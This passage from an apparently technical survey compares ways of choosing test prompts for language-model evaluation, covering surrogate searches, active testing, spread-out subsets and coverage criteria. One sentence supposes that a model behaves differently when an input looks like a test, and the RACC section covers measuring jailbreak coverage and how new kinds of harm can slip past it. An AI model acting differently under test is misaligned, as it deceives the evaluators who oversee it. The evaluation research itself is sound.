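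Huang and colleagues compared this search with random selection from an existing pool. They also had Gemini 3 Pro write new questions, either without guidance or using the surrogate's choices as examples. In a further version, each new question had to belong to a specified topic. The table shows the results with raw embeddings, including the share of tests that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed. The diversity score combines the spread of the failures across topics with the spread of their embeddings.

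| Method | StrategyQA failures | Diversity | GSM8K failures | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts from the pool | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Surrogate search of the pool | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions, surrogate's examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| The same, with specified topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

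Raw embeddings did badly at estimating averages but were useful for finding failures. With them, the search of the pool found almost three times as many failures as random selection on StrategyQA and more than four times as many on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Tuned embeddings did slightly worse. A search can succeed with rough predictions because it only needs to pick out prompts more likely than average to fail. The surrogate also starts from other models' past results, so distance between prompts may explain only part of the gain.

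Specifying topics made the failures on StrategyQA more varied, but the failure rate fell below that of unguided generation. Guidance helped more when the target model was stronger. GPT-5 failed on 18.9% of the StrategyQA-style questions generated with specified topics and tuned embeddings, compared with 5.1% of those generated without guidance.

Huang and colleagues solved 80 of the generated questions themselves and found that eight of the reference answers, which came from Gemini 3 Pro, were wrong. On five of these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the grader marked it correct. In this small sample, the errors led the grader to accept wrong answers more often than to reject correct ones.

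### BayesAME and the limits of past results

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) turns other models' scores into an explicit distance between prompts. For pass-or-fail results, this distance is the share of earlier models that passed one prompt and failed the other. The kernel is α · exp(−β · distance), with α and β estimated from the target's results. Like ProEval, BayesAME chooses the prompt that is most informative about the average score. It stops when the estimate is stable and its uncertainty interval is narrow enough for the evaluator.

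Two prompts are at distance zero from each other if each earlier model had the same result on both, even though the new model may behave differently on them. Ten earlier models can produce at most 1,024 patterns of passes and failures, so some of the 1,890 MMLU-Pro questions in the experiments would have to share a pattern. When too many prompts share a pattern, BayesAME selects tests at random, because choosing them by the kernel can make the estimate worse. Using each model's probability for the correct answer instead of pass or fail makes most patterns unique.

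Cordero Encinar and colleagues compared methods using an error score that covers all test-set sizes and gives more weight to errors in larger sets. On MMLU-Pro with probabilities, a plain average of random questions scored 27.8, where lower is better. The surrogate reduced this to 17.1 with random questions and 13.1 with chosen ones, so it again accounted for most of the gain. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tried adding prompt embeddings to the other models' scores and found no tangible improvement.

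The same comparison included ProEval's score kernel, which did worse than a plain average in 23 of 24 settings. This is partly because the error score favours large test sets, while ProEval's main results use very small ones. ProEval also averages the surrogate's predictions over all prompts, including tested ones, whereas BayesAME keeps the measured scores for those. The comparison also left out ProEval's rule for withholding an estimate.

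The largest errors came when the target models were much stronger than the earlier ones. On MMLU-Pro with probabilities, ProEval then had an error score of 571, compared with 41 for a plain average and 27 for BayesAME. The same problem can arise when evaluating a new frontier model, which may be better than every model in the historical data.

### Active testing: using a surrogate only to choose

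In active testing, the evaluator draws prompts at random but gives a higher probability to those where the surrogate predicts a large loss. The evaluator then weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling. In the simplest version, a prompt that is twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, although a bad surrogate can make it noisier.

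Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a language model as the surrogate, giving it a few labelled examples in its prompt. Across four text-classification tasks and several versions of Llama 2, an older open model, the estimation error was typically 32% lower than with uniform random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion. When the researchers also used the surrogate to fill in results for untested inputs, the estimates were usually much worse, because its mistakes fed directly into them.

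With a poor surrogate, active testing can be less accurate than random sampling. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with 1% of the prompts, active testing with a random forest, a simpler statistical model, had an average error of 0.080 over the nine datasets, compared with 0.067 for a plain average of random prompts. Wrong labels can also cause failures. Berrada and colleagues traced one to a sentiment dataset in which 75% of the 45 examples with the highest loss were mislabelled. Removing high-loss examples solved the problem.

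### The missing test of a maximin design

The closest experiment to a maximin design with a learned distance is a baseline in Cordero Encinar and colleagues' comparison. The baseline chooses questions that cover the benchmark well, measuring similarity by the correlations between earlier models' results. It did worse than a plain average of scores on random questions in 23 of 24 settings, and often many times worse with pass-or-fail scores.

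This doesn't show that spreading tests is harmful when the surrogate is good. The baseline assigns every question to its nearest test and weights each test's result by the number of questions assigned to it. If one test is assigned 30% of the questions, whether that test is passed or failed changes the estimated average by 30 percentage points. A Gaussian process could combine results from several tests instead.

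To isolate the effect of the design, an evaluator would use the same surrogate for every set of tests. The score kernel already provides a distance,

d(x, x′)² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′).

In the five-model example, prompts A and B are at distance 0, and both are at distance 1 from C. The evaluator could use this distance to choose 1% of the prompts by farthest-point sampling, fit ProEval's surrogate to the results, and compare its error with the errors from random and variance-based selection. The comparison should include the largest error on any untested prompt as well as the error in the average, because the maximin argument concerns the largest error. Huang and colleagues have released their code and data, so much of this test should be possible without running any model again.

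## Spread-out test suites compared with random ones

An evaluator who only averages scores and ranks models needs a subset whose average score is close to that of the whole pool, not a surrogate. Random selection achieves this on average because each prompt is equally likely to be chosen wherever it lies in the embedding space, whereas spreading the prompts evenly makes some more likely to be chosen than others.

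### What an evenly spread suite measures

A random subset contains prompts from each region of the embedding space roughly in proportion to the region's share of the pool, while an evenly spread subset contains them roughly in proportion to the region's volume. A plain average of the results on the evenly spread subset therefore gives sparse regions more weight than they have in the pool, and dense regions less.

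Suppose a pool has ten prompts on a line. Eight are short sums at 0, 0.1, ..., 0.7, and the model passes all of them. The other two are long proofs at 5 and 10, and the model fails both, so its pass rate over the pool is 80%. Farthest-point sampling with three tests starts at 0, then adds 10 and 5. The model passes only the test at 0, so the unweighted average of the results is 33%.

An evaluator can correct this by assigning every prompt in the pool to its nearest test and weighting each test's result by the share of prompts assigned to that test. Here the test at 0 gets eight prompts and the other two get one each, so the estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 80%.

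The corrected estimate is exact only because the model does equally well on all eight sums. In general, its error is the average difference between a prompt's success rate and that of its nearest test. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error is at most L times the average distance from a prompt to its nearest test. In the example, that average is 0.28, while the largest distance, the covering radius h, is 0.7. For estimating a mean, a design that keeps the average distance small is therefore better than one that keeps the largest distance small.

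Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and equally noisy results, the three tests are as precise as about 1.5 equally weighted ones. If the model passes each sum with probability 0.9, a single run at 0 will fail 10% of the time, and each failure will lower the estimate by 80 points. Placing several tests among the sums would solve the problem but make the suite more like a random one.

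Whether the change in weights is a mistake depends on where the pool came from. In a log of user prompts, dense regions are what people ask about most, and an average should reflect that. In a benchmark, a dense region may exist only because one type of question was easy to write. An evaluator may prefer to give that region less weight, but the result is a different score from the benchmark's own.

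### Subsets of a single benchmark

Kjorvezir and colleagues compared neighbouring prompts as part of a larger study of spread-out subsets. They linked every two prompts whose embeddings were within a threshold distance δ of each other, then searched for the largest set of prompts with no links between them. Like the earlier method of removing near-duplicates, this guarantees h ≤ δ.

Using their recommended settings, they compared this subset with 1,000 random subsets of the same size on the results of 66 models. The threshold was the 20th percentile of the distances between prompts, and it removed 63% to 74% of each benchmark. The rank correlation is 1 if the subset puts the models in the same order as the full benchmark. The score error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on the subset and on the full benchmark.

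| Benchmark | Tests | Rank correlation, spread-out | Rank correlation, random | Score error, spread-out | Score error, random | Random subsets less balanced across categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 96% |
| IFEval | 200 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 92% |
| Omni-MATH | 332 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 | over 99% |

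The spread-out subsets ranked models almost as accurately as random ones, but their score error was 1.6 to 3 times as large. On MMLU-Pro, more than 95% of random subsets ranked the models better than the spread-out one did. Across all 2,558 combinations of benchmark, encoder, distance, threshold and search method, the median spread-out subset did better than only about 16% of random subsets of the same size.

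The change in weights explains why scores were distorted more than rankings. In a subset of 281 MMLU-Pro prompts, the combined share of mathematics and physics fell from 24% to 13%, while the share of biology and health rose from 12% to 21%. If a model scores 20 points higher on biology and health than on mathematics and physics, moving a tenth of the total weight from the second pair to the first raises its overall score by 2 points. If most models have a similar advantage, their scores rise by similar amounts and their order hardly changes. On Omni-MATH, the most aggressive thresholds also selected easier problems, with an average official difficulty of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 for the full benchmark.

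Rank correlation can be high even when the top models change. At the mildest threshold, the overlap between the subset's top five models and the true top five averaged 0.68, where four shared models score 0.67 and five score 1. The sampling baselines averaged 0.79. An evaluator who wants to identify the best model therefore has less reason to be confident than a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

Spread-out selection achieved its better category balance without using category labels. If labels exist, an evaluator can get balance more directly by randomly drawing the same number of prompts from each category. On the three benchmarks with labels, this method gave rank correlations of 0.979, 0.990 and 0.996, at least as high as those of the spread-out subsets.

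Kjorvezir and colleagues also emphasize reproducibility, because repeated searches with different random seeds produced nearly the same rankings. A published subset is valuable if many laboratories use it, but a random subset can be published and shared too. Reproducibility also doesn't remove error, since everyone who uses the same unrepresentative subset gets the same wrong score.

Other selection methods followed the same pattern. At the 20th-percentile threshold, the average rank correlation was 0.983 for the spread-out subsets, 0.982 for k-center and 0.986 for random selection. The k-medoids method, which chooses prompts so that the average distance from any prompt to the nearest chosen one is small, reached 0.987 and had a lower score error than the spread-out subsets. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the error of a weighted average depends on the average distance, not the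 covering radius.

### Thirty-five benchmarks at once

One large experiment appears to contradict these results. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that an embedding-based method clearly beat random selection when choosing 70 to 200 prompts from a pool of 61,498. The pool combined 35 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use, with results from 18 models.

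Their method, facility location, takes its name from the problem of siting warehouses near customers. If w_ij is the similarity between prompts i and j, it selects the set A that maximizes

Σ_i max_{j in A} w_ij,

the total similarity between each prompt in the pool and its most similar test. This amounts to keeping the average distance small. A lone outlier contributes only one term to the sum, so facility location usually covers the large groups first.

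The table gives errors relative to the true score, so predicting 57% when the truth is 60% counts as an error of 5%. The error by capability is the average over the five benchmark categories. It is larger than the error in the overall score because, in the overall score, an overestimate in coding can cancel an underestimate in mathematics.

| Method | Overall error, 80 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts | Error by capability, 80 prompts | Error by capability, 200 prompts |
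|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Farthest-point sampling | 13.9% | 10.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |

Facility location had the best average performance across all budgets, ahead of twelve other selection methods and random selection. Farthest-point sampling, the method closest to a maximin design, had a larger overall error than random selection at each of the four budgets that Yao and colleagues tabulate. With 200 prompts, however, it had a smaller error by capability than random selection.

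The main difference from the single-benchmark study is probably the average being estimated. Kjorvezir and colleagues weighted every prompt equally, while Yao and colleagues weighted every benchmark equally, even though the benchmarks range from 30 to 14,042 prompts. A uniformly random sample of 80 prompts would contain about 34 from the two largest benchmarks and, on average, none from about 17 of the 35, leaving those 17 out of the estimated average. Giving more weight to sparse parts of the pool therefore brings the sample closer to equal weighting of benchmarks, though it would be an error if every prompt counted equally.

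Yao and colleagues also helped their method spread tests across benchmarks by setting the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so a test in one benchmark does not count as covering prompts in another. This rule can't fully explain the method's advantage, since facility location still beat random selection without it. But they did not compare their method with drawing two or three prompts at random from each benchmark, which would match the equal weighting without using any embeddings.

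Two further details make the result less general. Yao and colleagues tuned one setting of facility location on the results of twelve models before testing it on the other six, so the method used some past results. They also embedded each prompt together with its answer or grading information where available, and this combined text may contain more information about difficulty than the prompt alone.

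If the advantage comes from weighting benchmarks equally, it should disappear within a single benchmark. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, ran facility location and a version of Kjorvezir and colleagues' method on individual benchmarks, keeping 20% of the prompts. Both methods often had substantially larger score errors than random selection, although the results varied between benchmarks. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because they used a smaller and older encoder. They also tested a method that repeatedly picks the prompt farthest from the last one chosen. This is a poor substitute for farthest-point sampling because it ignores all but the last choice, so it can jump back and forth between two ends of the pool.

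### The risk of an unlucky random draw

Random selection is accurate on average, but an evaluator usually draws only one subset, which may be unusually easy or hard. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models doesn't remove this risk, because models tend to fail the same questions.

Suppose an evaluator draws N prompts at random from a benchmark of n and tests M models on them. Let σ be the standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts, and ρ the average correlation between two models' scores. The average error over all the models then has a standard deviation of

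s = σ · √((n − N)/(N(n − 1))) · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

As M grows, the last factor falls only to √ρ. With 100 prompts drawn at random from a benchmark of 1,000, σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, s approaches 2.1 percentage points. Even with many models, about one draw in twenty shifts their average score by more than 4 points.

Their remedy, BestRand, uses a few probe models to reject unrepresentative draws. The evaluator draws a random pool four times as large as the intended suite and runs five probe models on it. A program then draws 128 random subsets of the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The method therefore selects the subset using the probes' scores, without using the distance between prompts.

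Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks, using models other than the probes. With 20% of the prompts, it reduced the average score error from 2.11 to 1.73 points on text benchmarks and from 3.65 to 3.14 on agent benchmarks. It also halved the risk of a large error compared with random selection and two methods that use past results. Rankings barely improved, because a shift in scores shared by all the models doesn't change their order. The gain in accuracy persisted when the probes had low scores and the tested models had high ones. Methods that learn more from past results can fail badly in that situation.

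Running a larger random subset is a simpler remedy. When N of the n prompts are run, the error of a random subset is roughly proportional to √((n − N)/N), so random selection would reach an average error of 1.73 points on the text benchmarks with about 27% of the prompts instead of 20%. Selecting a subset with BestRand costs almost nothing if the probes' results already exist. Otherwise, the evaluator has to pay for the probes, which cost as much as four full runs of the benchmark, and BestRand becomes cheaper than random selection at this average error only after testing more than 50 models.

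Choosing a maximin suite involves little or no chance, but that doesn't make the suite representative. In Kjorvezir and colleagues' study, 93% of spread-out subsets ranked the models better than the worst of 1,000 random subsets did. Spreading therefore usually avoided the most extreme failures, but its typical result was slightly worse than that of random selection.

### Failure regions that a covering design must hit

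The case for spreading tests evenly is stronger when the evaluator is looking for failures. Suppose a model fails on every input within distance h of some input c. If the design has covering radius h, at least one test lies within h of c, so the evaluator sees a failure. This argument doesn't require a kernel, a surrogate or any assumption about how smooth f is elsewhere.

In the triangle experiment, annealing placed 100 tests with a separation of about 0.08 in a triangle of area 0.5. Once the evaluator has checked the design for gaps, h is at most 0.08. A disc of that radius has an area of 0.020, or 4% of the triangle, and the design is certain to hit it. A suite of 100 uniformly random tests would miss it with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. So for a single failure region of this size, spreading the tests out removes a risk that was already small.

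The advantage grows with the number of failure regions. If a model has ten separate failure regions of this size, 100 random tests miss at least one about 15% of the time, while the spread-out design hits all ten.

The advantage of spreading tests out almost disappears for much smaller failure regions. Suppose the model fails on a disc that fills 0.1% of the triangle and could be anywhere. A random suite of 100 tests hits the disc about 9.5% of the time. No arrangement of 100 tests can do better than 10%, because each test has at most a 0.1% chance of lying inside the disc. An evaluator worried about small, isolated failures needs more tests or a search that uses earlier answers to choose new tests, as ProEval's does.

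More dimensions also reduce the advantage if inputs are spread uniformly. A ball of radius h fills at least 1/N of the domain, by the volume argument, and random tests miss a region of exactly that size 37% of the time. But real coverings need a larger h than this minimum. In 11 dimensions, if h is 20% larger, the ball fills 7.4/N of the domain, and random tests miss it only 0.06% of the time. The guarantee then applies only to regions that a random suite would almost certainly hit.

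A covering design helps most when prompts are unevenly spread, as real prompts are. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts includes three in a rarely used language, and the model fails all three. These three lie within h of one another and farther than h from every other prompt. A random suite of 100 prompts has a 97% chance of including none of them, while a suite with covering radius h must include at least one.

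The argument assumes that failures fill whole regions of the embedding space. The earlier comparison of neighbouring benchmark questions with matched controls gave little support for this. Failures that depend on a visible feature of the prompt, such as its language or a format that triggers refusals, are more likely to form regions. An evaluator can look for these failures by spreading tests across the values of the feature itself.

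A test inside a failure region can also pass by luck. If the model fails there half the time, a single run misses the failure half the time, and five runs all miss it about 3% of the time. A model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test, so a suite can cover a failure region without revealing the failure.

### Coverage measured inside the model

An evaluator can measure how much of a model's internal activity a suite triggers, instead of the distance between prompts. The idea comes from software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. In its simplest form, neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Evaluators use it, as they use maximin designs, to vary their tests in the hope of finding faults.

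Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, asked whether test suites with higher neuron coverage reveal more errors. They tested several coverage criteria on transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2, which are old and small by current standards. For classification tasks, they started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that the model still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong.

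Both additions raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In models that generate text one token at a time, as chatbots do, coverage measured by counting unusually high or low activations rose by 0.216 with the harmless copies and by 0.221 with the errors. Across all criteria, the errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless copies, so almost all the increase came from adding inputs, whether or not they exposed a fault.

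Neuron coverage was a better measure of variety. It rose as expected with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 settings, and with the balance between categories in 30 of 33. When Ren and colleagues used it to help generate new inputs, the number that fooled the model increased by less than 5%. A suite can therefore score well on neuron coverage because it is diverse, without finding many more errors.

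Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, explain this weakness by pointing out that any change in meaning activates different neurons, whether or not it matters for safety. Their alternative measures coverage only along directions related to harmful requests. They run a small set of harmful prompts through the model, record its internal state on each, and use principal component analysis to find the directions v_j in which those states vary most. For a new prompt x with internal state a(x), the activation of concept j is

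v_jᵀ(a(x) − μ),

where μ is the average state over the harmful prompts. Six criteria then measure how fully a suite covers these concepts, separately and in combination.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, adding effective jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce harmful content) to a suite raised its coverage, while adding harmless or repetitive prompts hardly changed it. Neuron-based criteria did not show this difference. Wei and colleagues also used their criteria to decide which tests to run first and to select attack prompts. Their criteria link coverage to faults more closely than neuron coverage does, but the directions they use come from harmful prompts that the evaluator already has. If a new type of harm activates none of those directions, a suite could reach high coverage and still miss it. An evaluator who projects embeddings onto a few dimensions takes the same risk.

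*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger link between coverage and faults in AI-written programs. It measures how many of the requirements in a programming request a set of tests checks. The method directs a language model's attention to one requirement at a time, and counts that requirement as covered if this makes the model assign a higher probability to a test. Tests generated to increase this coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults on two coding benchmarks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to increase code coverage.

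One of their examples shows why the choice of what to cover matters. A function must return the average of the integers from n to m, or −1 if n is greater than m, but a faulty program leaves out the second rule. Two ordinary tests execute every line of that program and pass, so code coverage is complete even though the second requirement is untested. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 covers that requirement and exposes the fault.

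The faults in this study are in programs, so the percentages don't carry over to prompt suites for language models. But a program can get each requirement wrong separately, whereas a neuron can activate in many harmless ways. An evaluator who can list what a model must do, such as refusing certain requests or following a format in each supported language, therefore has better reason to expect that spreading tests over that list will reveal more faults than spreading them over neuron activations.
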